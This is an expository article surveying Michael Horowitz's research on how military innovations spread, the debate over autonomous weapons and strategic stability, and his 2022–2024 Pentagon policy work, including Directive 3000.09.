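# Michael Horowitz's scholarship on military AI and autonomous weapons, and its influence on Pentagon policy

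## How military innovations spread: the theory and its application to AI, 2010 to 2018

Michael C. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how new military technologies spread between countries and how they affect the balance of power and the risk of war. He has a BA from Emory University and a PhD in government from Harvard, and an early author profile on Fifteen Eighty Four, a Cambridge University Press blog, lists previous work at the Department of Defense. At Penn he became a named professor and director of Perry World House, the university's global policy center. He won the International Studies Association's 2017 Karl Deutsch Award for early-career work, according to his profile on the blog Duck of Minerva. In April 2022 he left Perry World House to set up the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and he returned to Penn in August 2024.

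Horowitz's writing on artificial intelligence grew out of his earlier, more general work on military innovation. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines why some new ways of fighting spread across the world while others stay with one or two countries. He defines a military innovation as a major change in how armed forces fight that lets them turn their resources into power more efficiently, so a new machine alone does not qualify. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has many uses across the economy and the armed forces. An autonomous weapon system is a much narrower category, which Pentagon policy defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that sorts drone footage for an analyst is therefore military AI but not an autonomous weapon.

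### Adoption-capacity theory

Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy was first with shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel hull. It still did not overtake Britain at sea, because internal disputes kept it from building these inventions into a strategy. Larsen (2018) recounts this history in *Power and Arms*, a master's thesis that sets out Horowitz's theory in detail. The case fits poorly with the view that good weapons spread fast because states that fall behind their rivals have a strong reason to copy them.

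Horowitz argued that the money and organizational change an innovation requires determine who adopts it, how fast it spreads and who gains power. He called this adoption-capacity theory.

Horowitz calls the financial demands of adopting an innovation its "financial intensity". This depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Low unit costs let a force buy a few examples and experiment, but a B-2 bomber, at one to two billion dollars, is too expensive for that. Commercial demand also helps innovations spread faster. Merchants wanted railroads to ship goods, which led to dense networks that every army could use.

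"Organizational capital" is an organization's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights in order to use an innovation. It can't be measured in money, so Horowitz relied on three indirect measures. A 2018 *Book Review* in YRIS, a student journal at Yale, describes how he coded them. He read internal documents to see how broadly a military defines its task. The US Marine Corps defines its objectives more broadly than the Army, so it should find new methods easier to absorb. He used budgets to see how much a military spends on experiments. He also counted the years since the last change of regime or defeat in a major war, on the view that organizations grow rigid with age and that defeat gives a military the chance to rebuild. He used the first country to master an innovation as the benchmark for how much organizational capital it requires. Larsen calls that benchmark flawed, since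 the requirement may fall over time.

The reviewer in YRIS makes a more basic complaint, that the book never fully defines organizational capital. This invites the circular argument that a state had the capacity to adopt an innovation because it did adopt it. Horowitz knew of this danger and insisted on measuring capacity in the period just before an innovation appears. That avoids the circularity but doesn't make his three measures good ones, and the third later drew the most criticism.

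Once the first user has shown what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, other states must choose whether to adopt it, counter it with something cheaper, ally with a state that has it, or move toward neutrality. A serious threat makes a state respond faster but does not determine which response it picks. Domestic politics also affects the choice. Archduke Charles of Austria had strategic reasons to copy Napoleon's mass army, but full mobilization would have threatened the regime, and the reform stalled. If a state does try to adopt an innovation, success depends on whether it has the money and the kind of organization the innovation requires. Major powers are especially likely to misjudge this, because the investments that made them strong under the old way of fighting can make it harder to change.

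For the balance of power, Horowitz makes two general claims. Expensive innovations favor states that are already rich. Organizationally difficult ones give a longer lead to whoever masters them, and they often trip up the established powers. Combining the two yields these expectations:

| Cost | Organizational change | Spread and typical response | Who gains | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
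| High | High | Very slow; most states counter or ally | The few rich states that can also reorganize, for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Slow, and mostly to richer states; others ally | Existing major powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Uneven; flexible organizations adopt, rigid ones do not | Newer and nimbler actors | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Nobody for long | None |

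The book's fourth case, battleship warfare around 1900, falls in the middle on both counts. The bottom row is inferred from the logic alone, without a case to support it.

### The aircraft carrier

Horowitz has often used the example of the aircraft carrier, including in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where it serves as a warning to the United States. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it first valued the carrier as a platform for planes that would act as spotters for battleships. The US and Japanese navies were rising powers with less invested in the battleship, and they worked out that a carrier could strike on its own as a mobile airfield. Horowitz credits Britain with inventing the technology but its rivals with the military innovation.

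Other accounts of the interwar period are similar. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes how three navies had similar technological opportunities, but the British one struggled to adapt its command structure and doctrine.

Aircraft carriers were hard to copy, even for countries that understood their value. Most countries cannot afford the ship, and a navy that has one must also operate it, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate ship and aircraft with its other forces. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, even though, as Al Jundi's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes, it had the money and could draw on experts who had learned from Germany's experience. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgment, was only just starting to build real competence. Most countries have not tried. They have preferred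 submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Albert Chavez's review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, and some have relied on the US Navy for protection.

All this fits the top row of the table well, though the fit may depend partly on how Horowitz defines successful adoption. YRIS objects that he requires something like a full American carrier group, which excludes France, with its smaller *Charles de Gaulle*. If partial adoption counted, carrier warfare would look less like an American monopoly. Britain would still have failed to exploit its early lead, and Horowitz later applied that part of the story to AI.

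### Bombs, battleships and suicide attacks

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but demand comparatively little reorganization, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. They widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, and many states that could have built them chose American protection instead. North Korea, a very poor country with a bomb, is the obvious problem for this account. Horowitz answers that nuclear weapons get cheaper as knowledge spreads and that a state can pay for a program gradually, which it cannot do with a carrier. This is reasonable, but a theory is harder to disprove when its key variable changes over time. YRIS prefers the simpler explanation that any state that wants the bomb badly enough will get it.

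The British battleship *Dreadnought*, which carried only big guns, so outclassed older ships that it made Britain's own large fleet obsolete. Germany had no such fleet to rebuild or abandon, so it could gain on Britain after an initial lag. The Royal Navy could still manage the change, because gunnery officers had to learn advanced mathematics but their job was still to win gun battles between large ships. Torpedo boats and submarines threatened that job, and Admiral John Fisher failed to move the navy toward them.

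Suicide terrorism differs from the other cases, and it is the one Horowitz analyzes statistically. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, a journal article published in 2010, the same year as the book, he puts the cost of a bomb at about $150. The organizational demands are far greater. A group has to find people willing to carry out attacks in which they are certain to die, train them differently and accept the loss of whatever they knew. Groups with long experience of other methods should therefore struggle to adopt the tactic, and the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both founded before it took off in Lebanon in the early 1980s, did not adopt it.

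To test this, Horowitz took a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006 and selected the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He then estimated how the probability of adoption changed with a group's age. For religiously motivated groups, it was between 50 and 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For other groups, it never passed 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz thinks the difference arose because religious groups had networks that passed on the know-how. Before the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa, for example, Al Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah despite their theological differences.

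### Is age the right measure?

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reexamined the case and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), which quotes his reply at length.

Gilli and Gilli first questioned the use of age as a stand-in for rigidity. Clayton Christensen, the business scholar from whom Horowitz took the idea of disruptive innovation, wrote about the troubles of large firms, not old ones. Gilli and Gilli therefore sorted the groups by size. If large organizations are rigid, they should be less likely to adopt innovations. In the tests, size sometimes had no effect and sometimes was associated with more adoption.

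Horowitz answered that Gilli and Gilli had misunderstood him. He said that his theory drew on a wider management literature, especially Rebecca Henderson's work on radical innovation in the equipment used to make computer chips, and gave no reason to expect size to matter. He also objected that their size bands were crude, with groups of 100 and 1,000 members in the same category. In the main text of his original article, Horowitz wrote that size is less likely to matter for disruptive innovations. But in a footnote that Gilli and Gilli quote, he wrote that size may reduce adoption and that the data to test this were lacking.

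Their complaint about how he counted age is more serious. Horowitz measured from a group's founding to 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and vanished within a year scores 23, the same as one that survived the whole period. The number therefore measures how recently a group was founded. Of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide attacks, 18 began after September 11, 2001, when the tactic was notorious and some people may have formed groups with it in mind.

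Horowitz replied that the date matters because groups founded before the tactic's debut, which he put at 1981, should adopt it less often than groups founded later. He had already predicted a break at about that time in the 2010 article. But a founding date is weak evidence of whether a group has grown bureaucratic, and bureaucracy was his explanation for the difference.

Horowitz also assumed that all these groups had an interest in suicide attacks because the tactic might help them survive, so he treated every group that did not adopt it as unable to. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how heavily mechanized each group's enemy was, reasoning that groups use suicide attacks to get around a stronger army. With that included, the effect of a group's age was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz countered that tanks have little to do with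 the bases, police stations and buses that bombers actually hit, and that the data on mechanization stop in 2001. Those are fair doubts about the rival explanation, but his own test still cannot distinguish groups that did not want to adopt the tactic from groups that were unable to.

Gilli and Gilli do not dismiss organizational barriers in general, since they used Horowitz's own work to identify such barriers in the spread of drone warfare. But their criticism of the suicide bombing case matters for AI, because that case is the book's only example of an innovation that is cheap to buy and hard to absorb, and much of military AI may fit that description.

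### AI as electricity

In the 2018 article, which applied the theory to AI, Horowitz argued that AI is an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank, though defense debates at the time sometimes treated it like a munition. It can steer a vehicle without supervision, pick objects out of images, or help a commander coordinate a battle. Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video automatically, relied on the same basic task as software that tags vacation photos. It is therefore more useful to ask which uses countries find for AI, and whether their armed forces can reorganize around those uses, than to ask which countries "have" it, as one would with nuclear weapons. By Horowitz's own definition, no military innovation based on AI yet existed in 2018, so he was stretching a theory of mature innovations to cover something unfinished.

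AI's cost was also hard to estimate. An MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by a distant pilot and one flown by an algorithm would look identical from outside because the difference is in the software, which is easy to copy. But training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, although running it takes much less. Horowitz did not claim to know which of these factors would matter most, and he worked through two scenarios.

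In one scenario Horowitz described, commercial AI drives the military uses. Companies in many countries copy one another for profit, some publish their tools openly, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015, and armed forces draw on the results. Military AI then spreads quickly, and the first mover's advantage soon shrinks. Horowitz thought this competition would resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel and chemicals more than the space race between two governments, with Singapore, Germany or Brazil as possible leaders or fast followers. Wealthy countries with small populations would have a particular reason to compete, since machines could make up for a shortage of recruits. If no country can keep a lead in quality, countries may compete on numbers again, using swarms of cheap systems to threaten a few expensive ones.

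The other scenario involves military uses of AI that have no obvious commercial counterpart, such as managing a battle at machine speed. Even image recognition needs protection against hacking and deception before an army can rely on it in the field. If such systems depend on classified research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, others will struggle to copy them. The leaders then gain more, and competition narrows to powers such as the United States, China and Russia. Even so, Horowitz doubted that AI would be as hard to copy as stealth aircraft, which he considered a historical outlier.

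The two scenarios point in opposite directions, and Horowitz said it was too early for a forecast. He was firmer about how militaries would have to change. In either scenario, they would have to promote people who understand algorithms and perhaps give up cherished equipment, and the leading power had the most to lose by refusing. France and Britain had tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940, as Germany did, but the Germans had a better idea of how to combine them.

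Horowitz already saw signs of resistance in the U.S. military. Project Maven was easy for the Pentagon to accept because it threatened nobody's status. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have led to an uncrewed armed stealth aircraft, but the Navy spent its money on a refueling drone to support crewed jets. He called that choice a possible "canary in the coal mine", while granting that the outcome would depend on much more than one program.

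Horowitz expected AI to make states anxious whether it spread slowly or quickly. If it spread slowly, they would fear a rival's lasting lead, and if it spread quickly, they would feel they had to race to keep up. In either case, an algorithm is harder to observe than an aircraft carrier under construction, so each side would be likely to assume the worst about the other.

Horowitz's analysis covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He chose this focus because he judged narrow applications the most likely to affect militaries over the following two decades, and because experts disagreed deeply about anything broader. Some expected general AI in the short to medium term, and others not for hundreds of years. In a survey he cited, only half of AI researchers thought a machine would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.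 He allowed that general AI could reward whoever developed it first, if they could lock in economic or military leadership before anyone caught up, but he thought a lead that large was unlikely.

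## Autonomous weapons, accidents and the risk of war: the work of 2015 to 2021

Horowitz had already joined a narrower debate about autonomous weapons when he applied adoption-capacity theory to AI in 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, wanted a treaty to ban them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with the same aim, which Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed. Horowitz neither joined the call nor argued for building the weapons. In his writing from these years, he held that the term "autonomous weapons" covered too many different machines for a single moral judgment. From 2019 he wrote more about the separate danger that such weapons could help start or widen a war nobody wanted.

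### Why definitions matter

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons depends on the words "select and engage", and Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, showed how ambiguous they are. If a homing munition selects its target, autonomous weapons have existed since World War II. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, uses its own radar to find a plane that the pilot often cannot see, and nobody campaigns against it. Israel's Harpy goes further, loitering until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroying it, whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. A loosely worded treaty could therefore outlaw weapons that armed forces have used for decades without opposition.

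Horowitz divided autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems. With a munition such as the Harpy, a person still decides to launch against a target or set of targets, so he saw few new moral problems. A platform would be a ship or aircraft that chooses its own targets, such as a Reaper drone with software that lets it hunt for insurgents. An operational system would plan a campaign, or even advise on whether to fight, in place of a general and staff. He believed that platforms needed much more thought, and that operational systems carried a "real and significant risk" that people would stop feeling responsible for the deaths they caused.

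Horowitz was less persuaded that autonomous weapons must always leave no one responsible. If a robot soldier massacres civilians, the programmer may never have imagined the situation and the commander may have had no way to predict it. He suggested holding the commander accountable anyway, as armies generally do for crimes by human troops. He admitted this would be unfair after a pure malfunction, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use only weapons they understood.

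Horowitz accepted that the claim that being killed by a machine violates human dignity had moral force, but he suspected that it rested on a romantic view of war. Britain suffered nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Somme, and he doubted that death by algorithm was worse than death by fire or cruise missile. He answered the fear that autonomous weapons would be uncontrollable by arguing that armed forces have little reason to deploy weapons whose behavior they cannot predict, though much of his later work gives reasons to doubt this.

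### The survey experiment

Campaigners also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Convention that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that 55 percent opposed the weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign for a ban.

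In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) examined whether this opposition depended on context. Some respondents got a plain question similar to Carpenter's. Others read versions that said the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. On the plain question, 48 percent were opposed, 38 percent in favor and 15 percent unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim, on the basis of public opposition, that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

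In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had presented respondents with the weapons' possible benefits but none of their possible harms, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. She added that 50 percent of respondents still opposed the weapons after reading the favorable versions. If so, the extra support came mostly from people who had been unsure.

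Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience and that his paper neither supported nor opposed a ban. He left out a version with clearly inferior weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to begin with. If opposition had survived the favorable versions, that would have been striking evidence for her side. This is a fair defense of the design, but it gives less support to his conclusion about the Martens Clause. Framing changes opinion on almost every subject, so if that were enough to rule out an appeal to the public conscience, the appeal could hardly be made against anything.

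Both surveys were American, and Horowitz used a convenience sample that was not nationally representative. An Ipsos poll in 26 countries in December 2018, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found 61 percent opposed to autonomous weapons and 22 percent in support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed*, proposed that such answers may reflect doubts about whether an unfamiliar technology works as much as they reflect moral objections. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Peace Research Center Prague's 2026 summary of a four-country experiment, notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often used terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

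### When speed kills

In "When Speed Kills", a 2019 journal article, Horowitz turned to strategic stability, a situation in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, he based the analysis on two features of autonomous weapons, their potential to act faster than people can and their potential to reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. He considered how each would affect arms races, deterrence in a crisis and escalation once a war has begun.

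Horowitz developed much of the same reasoning with Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their joint report, *AI and International Stability*.

Speed affects an arms race because its value depends on how fast the rival is. If one side's weapons react faster than a human operator can, the other side may feel it has to remove its operators too, even if it would rather keep them. This pressure is worse because a rival's software is hard to observe, as Horowitz had stressed in 2018. Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an "AI arms race" was overblown, since military spending on AI was still modest and looked much like the earlier adoption of computers. They worried more that states would cut testing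 short to field a system before a rival did. Competition may have similarly rushed poison gas into use in World War I.

In a crisis, a government may want its forces to defend a disputed border without starting a war. Soldiers can usually interpret an order like that, while an autonomous system follows its program even if the program no longer fits the situation. If it then fires, the other side has to guess whether the shot was a deliberate signal or an accident. Software also makes deterrent threats harder to believe, because a state could announce that its weapons will respond automatically to an attack but would struggle to prove it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the opponent doesn't know that the driver can no longer swerve.

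Once war has begun, leaders who expect to lose within hours may take drastic steps that they would have rejected with more time to think. Ending the war could also be difficult if autonomous weapons are out of contact and can't be recalled. Slow communication caused a similar problem with human troops, who fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that a treaty to end the War of 1812 had been signed.

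Horowitz and his coauthors also noted possible effects in the other direction. Better analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time by reassuring them that no surprise attack is under way. Their overall argument relied on logic and historical analogy because rival autonomous forces had not yet met in a real crisis.

### Automation bias and the Petrov case

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not always prevent accidents. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases people had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect information from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

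This is automation bias, trusting a machine more than its known accuracy warrants. Horowitz and colleagues also cite flight simulator experiments in which people used very good but imperfect automated aids. They tended to miss problems the aid did not flag, and to follow its advice even when their own training suggested the plane was in danger. People can also err the other way and reject an algorithm that outperforms them, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Horowitz later ran his own experiment on the subject.

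The best-known nuclear example is from 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty and a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system's confidence rating was "highest". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50. He later said he had a funny feeling in his gut, and he correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

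Petrov did not succumb to automation bias, although the display encouraged it. The satellites had detected flashes of light, and the software presented them as missiles. Horowitz and his coauthors argue that a screen reading "flash" would have been safer, although the officer would have needed more time to interpret it. Machine learning would not easily solve the underlying problem, because there are no real surprise nuclear attacks to learn the warning signs from. A system could also perform perfectly through years of peace and win leaders' trust, even though they would not know how it would behave in a crisis.

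### Nuclear weapons and the second-strike hypothesis

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green hypothesize that states will accept such risks and automate more when they are less sure of their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A confident state can wait when a warning is ambiguous, while one that fears losing its whole arsenal, or the means to command it, has more to gain from faster warning and automatic procedures.

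Their main example is the Soviet system Perimeter. Accounts differ on how automated it was and whether it ever became operational. In the usual version, officers would activate it in a crisis, and it would use light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the General Staff, it would wait between about 15 minutes and an hour and then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. The Soviets did not tell the Americans about it, which makes little sense if the aim was to deter them. Former Soviet officers said the purpose was to calm their own leaders, who would not have to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew retaliation was assured. So automation adopted out of insecurity might, in some circumstances, make a hasty launch less likely.

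China offers some further support. The three authors cite research finding that Chinese officials worried most about missing a real attack, whereas American officials worried most about false alarms, and that China was investing heavily in AI to identify attacks sooner. These examples were chosen to fit the hypothesis and don't test it systematically. Automation also had advocates in the United States, their example of a secure state. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that America might need an automated, AI-based response system to preserve its deterrent. That fits the hypothesis if it depends on how vulnerable people believe their country to be, but such beliefs are harder to measure than the size of a missile force.

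Insecure states may also want uncrewed nuclear bombers or submarines. Bombers that stay in the air are harder to destroy in a first strike, and uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 hours, while the longest B-2 bomber missions had lasted about 40. But states can send bombers on patrol, unlike missiles, and an uncrewed bomber depends on software and radio links that can fail or be hacked. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, which was a serious embarrassment and would have been far worse with a nuclear bomb on board. US Air Force generals said they wanted crews on such missions. Russia was developing Status-6, a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo that would need more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall the torpedo, its diplomats would be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was on its way.

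Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could also affect nuclear stability. A state that expects to lose a fast conventional war might put its nuclear forces on higher alert or let field commanders decide when to launch. Some analysts also feared that swarms of sea drones could find missile submarines, the most secure part of most arsenals. Horowitz and his coauthors were skeptical because small drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, data travels poorly underwater, and an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. Still, a government that wrongly believed its submarines could be found might take the same dangerous precautions. Horowitz and his coauthors left open whether automation would help or harm nuclear stability on balance, but they considered the potential risks large.

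### Confidence-building measures

In this period Horowitz favored confidence-building measures, voluntary steps between states meant to prevent accidental or inadvertent war. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argue that states without combat experience of a new technology cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war, and that talking to one another could help them learn sooner and more safely. Horowitz and his co-authors did not expect Cold War measures to work again without changes.

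The CNAS report turned this into specific proposals, which Horowitz and Scharre offered as ideas to examine and did not endorse outright.

| Proposal | What states would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public norms | Publish principles for military AI, as the Pentagon did in 2020 | Principles ring hollow if conduct contradicts them |
| Academic dialogues | Let experts from rival countries meet unofficially | Experts cannot commit their governments |
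| Military talks | Have officers explain deployments in private | Talks are hardest when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | Agree on written rules, binding or not | Details may derail talks, and cheats may gain |
| Public backing for testing | Have leaders stress the need for rigorous tests | Critics may fear it will discourage experiments |
| Openness and common standards for testing | Describe test procedures or agree on shared ones | A rival's weapons may become more reliable |
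| Joint civilian safety research | Let scientists work together on AI safety | Results may help a rival's armed forces |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules for how autonomous craft behave near foreign forces | Some states may gain by breaking the rules |
| Markings | Use lights, paint or radio signals to show a craft's autonomy | Others may misread or distrust the signal |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain disputed zones | Staying out may look like giving up a claim |
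| Human control of nuclear launch | Renounce automatic retaliation | States that fear a decapitating strike may refuse or cheat |
| No uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Keep crews on nuclear-armed bombers and submarines | Some states may want them to secure a second strike |

The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 later took the form of a non-binding code. The incidents agreement is the most developed idea on the list. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous maneuvers by their navies and arranged regular consultations. A version for autonomous systems could add advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. Other states could see whether a drone kept to the rules without inspecting its software. A state could start on its own by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only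 if fired upon.

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that such agreements do not always work. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. China and India fought in 2020 despite their border agreements, though both sides mostly avoided firearms, as agreed. In World War I, the old rules for stopping ships collapsed because submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

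### The case for a preventive ban

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at Bundeswehr University in Munich, both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and had already concluded that a treaty on autonomous weapons was needed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) begin with how easily the technology spreads. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state program, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and steal, and runs on parts made for civilian markets. They expect that if one leading state deploys autonomous weapons, others will follow.

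Altmann and Sauer then imagine two hostile swarms close together in a crisis. Each must react to signs of attack within a split second to survive. One swarm's software might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fire, and the other swarm would fire back before anyone could intervene. Nobody could test this interaction in advance, because rivals don't train together. They point to commercial algorithms that have already behaved like this. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Automatic circuit breakers halted trading during the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, but no authority could do the same for two armies. Swarms would also make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting, since they are cheap, hard to defend against and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk.

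Horowitz accepted much of this. He had used the flash crash as a warning himself, and he agreed that commercial technology would spread autonomy widely. In 2016 he expected armed forces to avoid unpredictable weapons out of self-interest, while Altmann and Sauer expected competition for speed to overcome that caution. By 2021 he and Scharre had moved toward Altmann and Sauer's view, writing that armed forces arguably treat safety as secondary when they fear falling behind. The two sides still disagreed about the evidence. Altmann and Sauer thought these weapons were bound to cause an arms race and would probably put missile submarines at greater risk, but Horowitz and his coauthors doubted both claims.

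The main disagreement was about the remedy. Altmann and Sauer wanted a binding treaty against weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people. The treaty would prohibit a practice rather than a technology, as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers did. They rejected a non-binding code based on the laws of war because it would do nothing for strategic stability. That objection applies less to an incidents agreement, whose purpose is stability. But it would mainly govern encounters in peacetime or a crisis, and states could still build the fast weapons that Altmann and Sauer feared most in wartime. Horowitz and Scharre called arms control worth exploring but left it outside the scope of their report, and they did not argue that a ban would fail.

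Any ban would be hard to verify, because autonomy lies in software that a state could change within minutes of an inspection. Altmann and Sauer therefore proposed putting a tamper-resistant "glass box" in each weapon to record what passed between it and its operator, so that investigators could check the data after a suspected violation. This would work only if the accused state handed over its records, and only after the weapon had been used. The approach Horowitz and Scharre preferred avoids that difficulty because it relies on behavior that outsiders can observe, such as whether a drone kept its distance from a foreign ship. Verifying a ban would require establishing whether a person or an algorithm chose the drone's target, which outsiders can't tell by watching it.

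## From scholarship to Pentagon policy, 2022 to 2024, and what became of it

Horowitz went to the Pentagon in April 2022 with a theory of how armed forces adopt new technology and a list of ideas for making military AI safer. Over the next two years he worked on several policies that resemble his earlier writing. The resemblance alone doesn't show that his writing caused them, because other officials often had their own reasons for wanting the same policies.

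### The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office

Colin Kahl, then the under secretary of defense for policy, created the office. He told Krueger (2025), who profiled Horowitz for Penn's alumni magazine, that his staff had no office for technologies such as AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. He wanted one that would identify technologies the military might need and work out how to integrate them. Kahl said he thought of Horowitz first because Horowitz studied the causes and consequences of military transformations. The two had also known each other since Kahl taught Horowitz, then 15, at a debate camp, so the research may not have been the only reason.

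In July 2023 the Pentagon merged the office with Force Development, which handles the policy staff's part in the defense budget and writes planning guidance for future forces. Horowitz became the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He also took on AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. He left in August 2024, five months before the Biden administration ended. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* reported that a spokesperson could not immediately say whether the Pentagon had chosen a successor.

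### Rating the Pentagon's adoption capacity

In January 2024 Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked Horowitz about the "adoption capacity" for AI and autonomy of his employer, the Defense Department, using a term from Horowitz's own theory. Horowitz answered that it was improving but "we have more work to do", according to the transcript, CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024).

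As evidence, Horowitz pointed to the fiscal year 2023 research and testing budget, the largest in the department's history. He also mentioned the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was meant to speed up the use of AI, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology and had begun reporting directly to the secretary of defense. He said his academic work would favor more spending on experiments, and such spending was indeed one of his measures of organizational capital. But budgets and new offices only make change possible. His theory is about whether a military then recruits, trains and fights differently, and he gave little evidence of that. One of his most concrete examples of AI in use was an Army effort to sort files for promotion boards.

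Horowitz was also assessing an administration he served. The department had published its first AI strategy in 2018, and Sasha Baker, his direct boss, told Krueger that almost everyone in Washington thought the military was too slow to adopt new technology, so the Pentagon would probably have made much of this investment without him. His own contribution is easier to see in Baker's account of how he built relationships among the budget, strategy and acquisition staffs and helped them decide which technologies would solve a real problem for troops. That fits the theory that organization matters as much as money, though a capable official without that theory might have done the same.

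### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, in addition to the tests and legal checks that every weapon must pass, but it does not ban any weapon.

Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for the risk to anything other than the target. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They look at test results, training and whether programmers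 can quickly correct unwanted behavior.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or uncrewed craft against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt, as are systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, describes these changes in the January 2023 revision, among others:

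| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Modified weapons | Unclear which changes need new approval | New approval if the algorithms, targets, mission or setting change substantially |
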